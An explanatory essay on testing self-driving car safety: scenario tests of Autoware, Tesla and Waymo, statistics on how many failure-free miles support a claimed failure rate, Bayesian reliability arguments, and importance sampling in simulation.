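| An oncoming car drifts into its lane | 51 of 51 | 109 of 153 (71.2%) |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 78 of 99 (78.8%) |

In both versions it passed the tests on following another car, stopping for a pedestrian at a marked crossing, dealing with a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light.

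The pedestrian results are the most alarming, because Autoware was travelling at only 5 metres per second (about 11 mph). When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a marked crossing, Autoware took between 1 and 3.1 seconds to start braking, and usually braked too gently. At marked crossings it reacted within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody. The 21 runs without a collision are mostly poor evidence of skill, because in 15 of them the car had passed the point where the two paths crossed before the pedestrian got there.

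The collision percentage also overstates how well the software handles an oncoming car that drifts into its lane. Avoiding that crash requires steering aside, but in 153 runs Autoware never moved sideways by more than 3.4 centimetres. In the 44 runs without a collision, either the oncoming car did not come far enough across to hit it, or the case ended before the two cars met.

### What a pass can hide

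Liu and colleagues count collisions and also place each run in one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, using measures such as how close the cars came and how long the software waited before moving again. They took some of the boundaries between categories from traffic law and studies of human drivers, and set others by engineering judgement.

By these measures many of the passes were over-cautious. Autoware overreacted to most cut-ins and stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind other cars, when the normal range is 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. It often waited 5 seconds or more before driving on after a pedestrian had left a marked crossing. This behaviour can hold up traffic. These cases could not show whether it would also cause rear-end collisions, because no other vehicle was following Autoware.

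In other tests, Autoware passed despite driving with too little caution. When a vehicle partly blocked the lane, it usually stopped well short, but in a third of the runs it drove past without stopping, once with only 24 centimetres to spare. At traffic lights it always made the right decision, but it overshot the stop line in all 98 stops, typically by about a metre. An overshoot of up to 1.2 metres counts as normal under the marking scheme, though a human examiner might not accept it.

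In the cut-in set, at least 43 of the 108 runs counted as high-risk, which by the thresholds means the car should have needed to brake at 4.41 metres per second squared or more. When the team calculated the braking each run required, only two runs in the set needed more than 2. Autoware's average braking was about 2 in nearly every run, whether the run required 0.11 or 4.88. It avoided a collision even in the hardest run, but the gap shrank to a fifth of its starting length. The set may have been easier than its labels suggest, and passing it is weak evidence that the software can brake harder when it has to.

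Testers can replace the pass-or-fail rule with a score. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle*, Wang, Rahimi and colleagues (2024) scored Autoware.ai, an older Autoware program, using an earlier form of the Michigan procedure, and called the results promising. A score preserves more detail, but depending on how testers calculate it, good driving in easy cases may offset a collision in a hard one.

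### The same score from a different six

Between 2025 and 2026, Autoware started passing the tests for cut-ins and for cars drifting over from the next lane, but started failing those for left turns across traffic and for joining a roundabout. Neither version explains these changes, and the total of "6 of 14" does not show them.

The choice of cases is one possible reason. In 2025 the team divided each range of situations into cells and tested the centre of every cell, and in 2026 they used the neighbourhood method. The number of cut-in cases fell from 46 to 36, and the number of left-turn cases rose from 53 to 91. All seven left-turn collisions in 2026 happened in runs that began 0.4 to 1.11 seconds from a collision. If the shortest time in the set had been 1.2 seconds, the software would have passed.

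The number of cases cannot fully explain the difference, though. Dropping ten cut-in cases could remove at most ten of the 14 earlier failures. In the roundabout test, which had 40 cases both times, the number with a collision rose from none to four. In the test with cars turning right into Autoware's path, which had 72 cases both times, it fell from 39 to three. The team may have moved the cases within the same ranges, or the software, the simulator or its settings may have changed.

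The comparison does show that when one collision is enough to fail, a narrow verdict can depend on which cases the testers include. If they had left out the four roundabout cases with collisions, Autoware would have passed. They were right to include them, because avoiding those collisions required braking of no more than 4.14 metres per second squared, well within what a car can do. Large failures depend much less on such choices. Autoware hit the pedestrian away from a crossing in 26 of 33 cases in both versions.

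### Ten cases on a track

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. They tested two competencies that Autoware had failed in simulation, responding to a car that turns left across its path and to a pedestrian who crosses the road away from a crosswalk. For safety, they used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The platforms adjusted their movements to the Tesla's position and speed so that each case would start correctly.

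The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five for each competency, with at least one at every risk level tested.

The team meant this to show that the method works on a track, and ten cases are too few to certify much. Five cases would probably expose a weakness as large as Autoware's with pedestrians but could easily miss a smaller one. For example, Autoware collided in three of the 72 cases in which another car turned right into its path. A tester who picked five of those 72 at random would miss all three about 80% of the time.

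### How Waymo tests for emergencies

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has its own scenario tests, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). The tests cover emergencies that other road users cause, such as a vehicle running a red light or a car suddenly changing lanes (Waymo, 2022). The company uses them before it lets its cars operate without a human behind the wheel.

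According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo draws its scenarios from systematic lists of the skills a car needs, research on human driving, and events its own cars have encountered on public roads. An outside tester would usually lack the last of these. Waymo runs the scenarios as structured tests and in simulation.

Waymo also applies a stricter test than whether the cars touched, comparing its car with a simulated model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. No real person meets that standard all the time. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used this model driver in a study of reconstructed fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that Waymo's simulated car entered, the car removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the model driver.

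In a comparison like this, a car can get credit for making an unavoidable crash less severe, which isn't possible under the Michigan rule. But the model driver starts with the same speed and position that Waymo's car had when the conflict began, so the comparison tests only the emergency response. The result is also based on 16 simulated events, and Waymo's own researchers did the study.

### When the emergency never happens

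Waymo's researchers ran into a different problem when they tried other organisations' tests on a track. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues took some of the hardest procedures they could find from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, and from the American road-safety regulator. Both organisations had written them for driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking.

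In one test of a Waymo car, a child-sized mannequin ran out from behind two parked cars. The mannequin needed a run-up to reach the right speed, so it started some way back, where the car's sensors could detect it before it moved. The car slowed down early, so there was no emergency to test when the mannequin emerged. The car also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further along the road.

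To create the emergency, the researchers parked two more vehicles in the way and put objects underneath them to block the sensors' view. They also deleted the junction and its stop sign from the car's digital map and covered the signs on the track. In another test, the car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary vehicle. The researchers had to replace the car ahead with a taller vehicle because the Waymo car could see over the original. They also shortened the gap in a cut-in test from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3. The Waymo car did not touch anything in any run, with or without the changes.

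A good driver would slow down early, so the car deserved to pass the unmodified test. But that pass gives no information about how the car would brake if a child appeared without warning, which is what the test's designers wanted to find out. The modified test gives some information about this, though for a car driving with an altered map.

In the Michigan tests, when another car turned left across its path, Autoware avoided a collision only in runs where it was already slowing down as the turn began. The tester had fixed the distance and the other car's speed, but Autoware's behaviour before the turn also affected the outcome.

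Schnelle and colleagues conclude that regulators and rating bodies cannot apply these procedures unchanged to driverless cars, and that passing them could create false confidence. They prefer large programmes of simulation and road testing like Waymo's. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this does not remove the difficulty with the hidden mannequin.

They also suggest using information from the car's planning software to decide when the mannequin should move. This would make the runs easier to repeat, but the tester would depend on the manufacturer for part of the test and would no longer be treating the car as a black box. The Michigan team avoided this with the Tesla by tracking its position from outside, although they tried only ten cases and did not have to hide the child.

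## How much failure-free use a claimed failure rate requires

The Tesla on the Michigan track passed all ten cases. If a car fails each case independently with the same probability p, it will pass all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This is about 5% for a car that fails 26% of the time, so a tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can rule out failure rates above 26%, but not lower ones. The calculation is only an illustration, because the ten cases were not a random sample of traffic.

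The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If n independent trials produce no failure, the upper confidence bound (the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, here at 95% confidence) is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top is very close to −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To support a claim of one failure per million miles, a tester therefore needs about three million miles without a failure.

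| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|
| 3 crashes per thousand miles (Autoware in simulated traffic) | 1,000 miles |
| 3 crashes per million miles (an average Michigan driver) | 1 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American roads in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure per billion hours (a common aviation requirement) | 3 billion hours |

It takes little driving to detect a very bad car. One as bad as Liu and colleagues found Autoware to be would crash about once every 330 miles. Lower claimed failure rates require more failure-free use, and a single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years to meet the requirement in the last row of the table.

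The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, though people often read it that way. Calculating that chance also requires a pre-test estimate of how likely the car is to meet the claim.

### When the car does fail

A large fleet will have crashes, and each one increases the mileage needed to support a claimed failure rate. With one failure the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, with two it becomes 6.3, and with ten it becomes 17. A fleet would need 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one, to support a claim that its death rate is no higher than the American average.

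The figure of 275 million comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to settle three claims about deaths, injuries and crashes.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
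| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is so demanding because the tester has to distinguish a small improvement from luck. Let H be the human rate and A the fraction by which the car improves on it. For a test at 95% confidence that has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the formula Kalra and Paddock use comes to

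n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A²H)

Because A, the improvement, is squared, halving it more than quadruples the miles required. A car that causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to be driven 215 billion miles to show it.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before selling them, at least for deaths and injuries, and recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes.

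The human figure in their crash column is a count of crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles each on average, but a fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the national totals for 2022 come to 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

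Some engineers thought Kalra and Paddock were wrong to count deaths. In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested comparing crashes instead, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags to stop most crashes from killing anyone. That would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. The comparison is sensible for a first check, but it can be used to draw conclusions about deaths only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. They won't be if the software avoids minor bumps but is bad at detecting pedestrians in the dark.

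### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before it came up for cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

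Engineers usually repair software when it fails, so Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. They used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, a system handling ten inputs a second would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

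They found one exception, a system that makes only one decision a day. If a tester can run each decision in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to about 16 months. Flight controls don't work like this, and neither do cars, which have to respond to traffic continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is

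t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. A 95% chance requires failure-free operation for 19 times as long as the period ahead.

There are good reasons to require a rate as low as one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, so the allowance for each has to be small.

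They therefore looked for other evidence to make up the difference, such as the developer's record with earlier products. If all n systems built with a method have been good, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next will also be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new system falls short. A record of ten successes is therefore far from enough to make up for the missing hours of testing.

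Another approach is to require less reliability from the neural network itself. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose black-box testing for a neural network that finds the runway during landing. In their example, failures that could destroy the aircraft must be rarer than one in a billion approaches, but the network may miss the runway once in 10,000, because conventional software monitors and limits its output. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that miss rate takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss. Much of the system's safety then depends on the monitoring software, which engineers can check under existing aviation software standards.

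This works well if the network and the monitor rarely fail on the same approach. Fog that hides the runway from one might also make the other fail. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini describe how programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm by experiment that failures are independent at these levels, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

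### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are a random sample from the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system is much more reliable at some computing sites than at others. Durand and colleagues propose that the applicant list the conditions of use and their expected proportions, then build a test set to match. Testers can include rare conditions more often than they occur in use if they weight the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling. A separate team would keep the test set away from the developers, who could otherwise tune the network to pass it.

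The trials must also be independent. Autoware's 108 clean cut-in runs would give a bound of 2.7% if they were independent, but they covered only 36 cases. If repeat runs of a case always had the same result, the bound would be 8%. Miles on the road have the same problem, since a car's fiftieth trip down the same street in fine weather adds little evidence to the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for one form of dependence by giving the software a separate probability of failing immediately after a failure.

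Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout. Durand and colleagues exclude software that keeps learning after approval, because the version in use would no longer be the one testers checked. Developers of driverless cars update them regularly, so this is the hardest assumption for them to satisfy.

### Starting with some confidence

Regulators usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. They may have simulation results, or proof that a simple backup system will stop the car if the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with road miles. The usual Bayesian method requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which is far more than anyone knows. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor had to make up.

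Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to cars. The assessor states how confident they are that the car meets an engineering goal, and gives the lowest physically plausible failure rate. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those statements gives the least favourable result.

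Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human one, and wants to be 95% confident that it is no worse than human. If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable possibility is that a car meeting the goal only just meets it, and a car missing the goal is only just worse than a human driver. Those two cars are the hardest to tell apart. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 on the good car and needs odds of 19 to 1. If p is the human rate and ε the goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds by

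e^((p − ε)n)

The odds have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the starting belief. In this example the test raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and by the same formula an assessor who began at 95% would not need to test the car at all. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a separate safety system that engineers have verified, together with the record of similar systems. That is plausible for a simple emergency stop. But evidence collected before the car has driven anywhere would have to be very strong to support a claim that the whole car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

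A single death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with the same 90% starting confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles if there are no deaths. If there is one, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion, because the least favourable possibility is now that a car meeting the goal almost never kills anyone. They set the lowest plausible rate at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely in a car that good, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car is good. Setting the lowest rate at one per 10¹² miles would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion, and few people could say which rate is right.

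No amount of driving can establish a failure rate lower than the goal, because the assessor has not stated how likely such rates are.

### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, failure-free use of an earlier version of the software doesn't count towards a reliability claim about a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence to come from the version the claim is about, and expects some road testing of each version. Even a small repair can introduce a serious new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit, and that the main way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

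Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs when the assessor also counts evidence from the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% certainty, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version had to drive.

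That last result seems paradoxical, since the assessor now has more evidence than before. It arises because they were 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but have no such confidence in the new one, only 80% confidence that it is at least as good as the old one. If a developer's checks directly justify 90% confidence in the new version, the assessor should say so and use that figure. A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the testing required, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one isn't.

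Other researchers have tried to reuse part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a car moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. If an assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. Each old scenario counts for much less than a new one, but reusing them can still help because scenarios in the new setting may be expensive.

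If the update was a response to a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start a new count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright (1997). If developers could restart the count after each failure, they could keep testing new versions until one passed by luck.

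Regulators can also accept that the evidence will be incomplete and limit how much harm a mistake can do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. A company deploys a few cars, uses their clean record to justify a limited further period of driving, and expands as the record grows. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they regard something like this as inevitable, because early safety claims always have a real chance of being wrong. With no other evidence, the expansion would be slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started with no opinion and saw a million miles without a failure could be 95% confident only that the next 53,000 would also be failure-free. The public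 would also be sharing the road with cars that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation still holds, but fleets are now much larger than they imagined. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet covered about 100 million miles in six months.

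Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
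| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals were calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, from the crash counts its figures imply (about 183, 80 and 3). They ignore chance variation in the human figures, which matters little because people drive billions of miles in these cities, but they also leave out any bias in how Waymo chose and adjusted the comparison.

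There is now plenty of data on injury and airbag crashes, and the injury result has changed little as the miles have accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo had only about three serious-injury crashes, but that is enough for a comparison because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

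Most of the dispute is about whether human drivers in general are the right comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Nobody has a reliable count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

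Drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag crashes, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is. Some Waymo cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

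Other gaps are harder to fill. Waymo has not been able to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow, so the record can't support a claim about driving in a place like Minneapolis in January.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that a low overall failure rate can also hide negligent driving, or risk that has moved from one group of people to another. Waymo's figures partly address this concern for pedestrians and cyclists, with 93% and 86% fewer injury crashes. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, against an expected 169, while at junctions it had 15 against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of its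 injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. With a mix this different, Bishop's shortcut of inferring deaths from crashes is unsafe, even though the change in mix may well be for the better in this case.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its car may have contributed. This is reasonable because police records don't count untouched human-driven cars either. But the comparison would therefore miss a Waymo car that brakes oddly and causes two others to collide.

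The figures combine every version of the software that has carried passengers. Waymo says that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each, and that recent versions account for most of the miles anyway. The combined figures are reasonable evidence about the service so far, but they apply to next month's update only if it is no worse than earlier versions, which Waymo tries to establish with its own tests before release. By the 3/p rule, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that a new version was no worse than human drivers on that measure. The whole fleet would drive that far in less than a month at the pace of early 2026.

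Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that may not match the rate in these cities. If the national rate did apply, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, and a single death in Waymo's record would put the upper bound on its death rate at 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Even a fleet that was really 80% safer would need about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing that it was any safer. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027.

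## How rare failures are estimated with fewer tests

Even a large fleet needs years to drive enough miles to measure a very low failure rate, so testers do much of their driving in simulation. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, and testers can run it on many computers at once. But crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as they are on the road.

If each run has a small probability p of ending in a crash, a tester who counts the crashes in n runs gets an estimate of p with a relative error of about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. When p is 3 in a million, roughly the chance that an average Michigan driver crashes in any given mile, that takes about 33 million runs. The 3/p rule requires far fewer runs, but it gives only an upper bound on p. With too few runs, the tester will probably see no crashes (the chance is 74% after 100,000 runs), and *Safe Start*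 (2026) points out that an estimate of zero doesn't show how large p is.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making crashes much more common in the test than in real traffic, and then counting each one for less. Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during a run, P(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and q(x) for its probability in the test. A run that ends in a crash counts as

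W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

crashes, and a run without one counts as zero. The estimated crash rate is the average over all the runs.

In the ideal case, the test makes every crash 10,000 times more likely, so a crash that normally happens in 3 runs per million happens in 3% of test runs. About 3,200 runs are then enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10% error. They produce about 96 crashes, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated crash rate is 96 × 0.0001 ÷ 3,200, or 3 in a million.

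To get close to this ideal, the tester has to know roughly which situations the car will crash in, which is difficult with a black box. Some methods learn this during the test. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used one to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a program that chooses disturbances based on the system's current state. The program learned to push a balancing pendulum in the direction it was already leaning.

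### How the Michigan test builds its traffic

The second half of the Michigan assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

The team begin with ordinary traffic. In the 2025 version of the study by Liu and colleagues, the other vehicles follow standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. Drivers who obey these formulas never crash, so the team add human error. At each moment, every driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and can also overlook a traffic light or sign. These errors cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and failures to give way at roundabouts.

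Next, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each manoeuvre u that a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies the chance of that manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, P(u), by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The result, V(u), is high when a manoeuvre is both plausible and dangerous. The program adds up each vehicle's V(u) values to get a total, C, and interferes only with the vehicle whose C is highest, while the rest drive as usual. Nobody can calculate how likely a black-box car is to crash, so the program uses a model of human driving in its place.

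The method comes from an earlier study of highway driving. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, choose the selected vehicle's manoeuvre with probability

q(u) = εP(u) + (1 − ε)V(u)/C

Here ε is the share of the time that the vehicle drives as it would in ordinary traffic. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in at a particular moment. Suppose also that cutting in is the only dangerous manoeuvre available.

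| Manoeuvre | Chance in ordinary traffic | Chance in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.002 |
| Anything else | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 2 |

The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights from every moment at which the program interfered.

In Part I of the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues print a different formula, q(u) = εV(u)/C, with ε set to 3,000. This can't be right as printed, because the values of V(u)/C add up to 1, so the values of q(u) would add up to 3,000. The 2025 version prints the same formula but explains that the program multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% for collisions at junctions and 1% for others. The limits stop one type of crash from dominating the test.

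### Checking the method on a highway

Feng and colleagues checked their method by also doing the test the slow way. They ran two simulated self-driving cars through 400-metre stretches of highway, in both ordinary and altered traffic, until each estimate was accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| | Miles per crash | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
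| First car | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| Second car | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 |

For comparison, they estimated that human drivers average 479,000 miles per highway crash. The two methods agreed on the crash rates to within the stated precision, and for the second car they also agreed on each of five types of crash. The program had altered fewer than 2% of the nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. The agreement is good evidence that the weighting works for cars about as safe as human drivers, at least in simple traffic.

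The second car crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests. In the ideal case, where every crash carried the same weight, about 620 tests would have given the required precision, but this experiment needed 23,200. When the team repeated the experiment with three values of ε, the average number of tests needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400.

In 2023 members of the same group published a faster version in *Nature*. It used dense reinforcement learning, in which a program learns when to make other vehicles misbehave by training mainly on the moments that matter for safety. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) put its speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times and describe building it into the open-source traffic simulator of the same name, which the Michigan team use. But the later accounts of the Autoware test describe the 2021 method with the fixed multiplier, so this speed-up may not apply to the test.

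### Autoware's crash rate

Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They based this figure on about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing.

At that pace, 33 million laps would take about a thousand years, so the team could hardly have tested a very safe car without a shortcut. Autoware was much easier to test because it crashed about once every 330 miles. Plain simulation over 33,000 miles would have produced about 100 crashes, enough to measure the crash rate to within about 10%. The Autoware result is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the highway experiment, which involved much rarer crashes and a direct comparison with ordinary traffic.

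The laps also uncovered three faults. The first was the replanning error that left the car stuck at a roundabout. The second was that Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. It reacted only once the other vehicle had entered its path, which caused several crashes at roundabouts. The third was that Autoware ignored traffic lights when predicting other vehicles' movements, a limitation its manual already acknowledged. While turning left on green, it stopped in the junction and blocked the traffic behind it because it predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep going despite facing a red light.

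The crash rate depends on choices that are easy to miss. In March 2025, Sun and colleagues had reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for the same software, from about 6,000 laps. They compared this with a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles and described Autoware as about 2,000 times worse than a human driver. The later papers use a human rate of 3.00. Both the earlier and later accounts give 936 hours of computing, so the team may have analysed the same simulations again with fewer laps, but they don't explain the change.

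The 2025 version by Liu and colleagues mentions leaving out laps in which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. This is reasonable when the simulator is at fault, but it can hide risk when the car is at fault, because a car that stops for no reason on a real roundabout may well get hit. The roundabout fault could therefore be one of the test's main findings and still not affect its crash rate.

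The team also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around Mcity, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The car had crashes similar to those in the simulation, including one with a virtual vehicle that ran a red light. This is some evidence that the results don't come from a badly simulated car, but the traffic came from the same model as before, and the software again received the true positions of the other vehicles.

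### What makes the estimate unbiased

Liu and colleagues describe their estimate of the crash rate as unbiased, meaning that if they repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true rate for the traffic they simulated. Any one estimate could still be far from that rate, and the simulated traffic could differ from real traffic.

Feng and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased as long as the test can still produce every situation in which the car might crash. Their rule satisfies this condition because, with probability ε, the selected vehicle drives as it would in ordinary traffic. The formula printed in Part I would not satisfy it, even with the probabilities divided by 3,000 to make them add up to 1, because it gives zero probability to any manoeuvre that the human stand-in could handle safely. A self-driving car with weaknesses that human drivers don't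 have might crash after such a manoeuvre, and the test would never produce that crash. The version with the multiplier and the limits avoids this problem if the remaining probability goes to ordinary driving.

Weighting also can't restore anything missing from the traffic model, because an event with zero probability in the model still has zero probability after the program multiplies that probability by 3,000.

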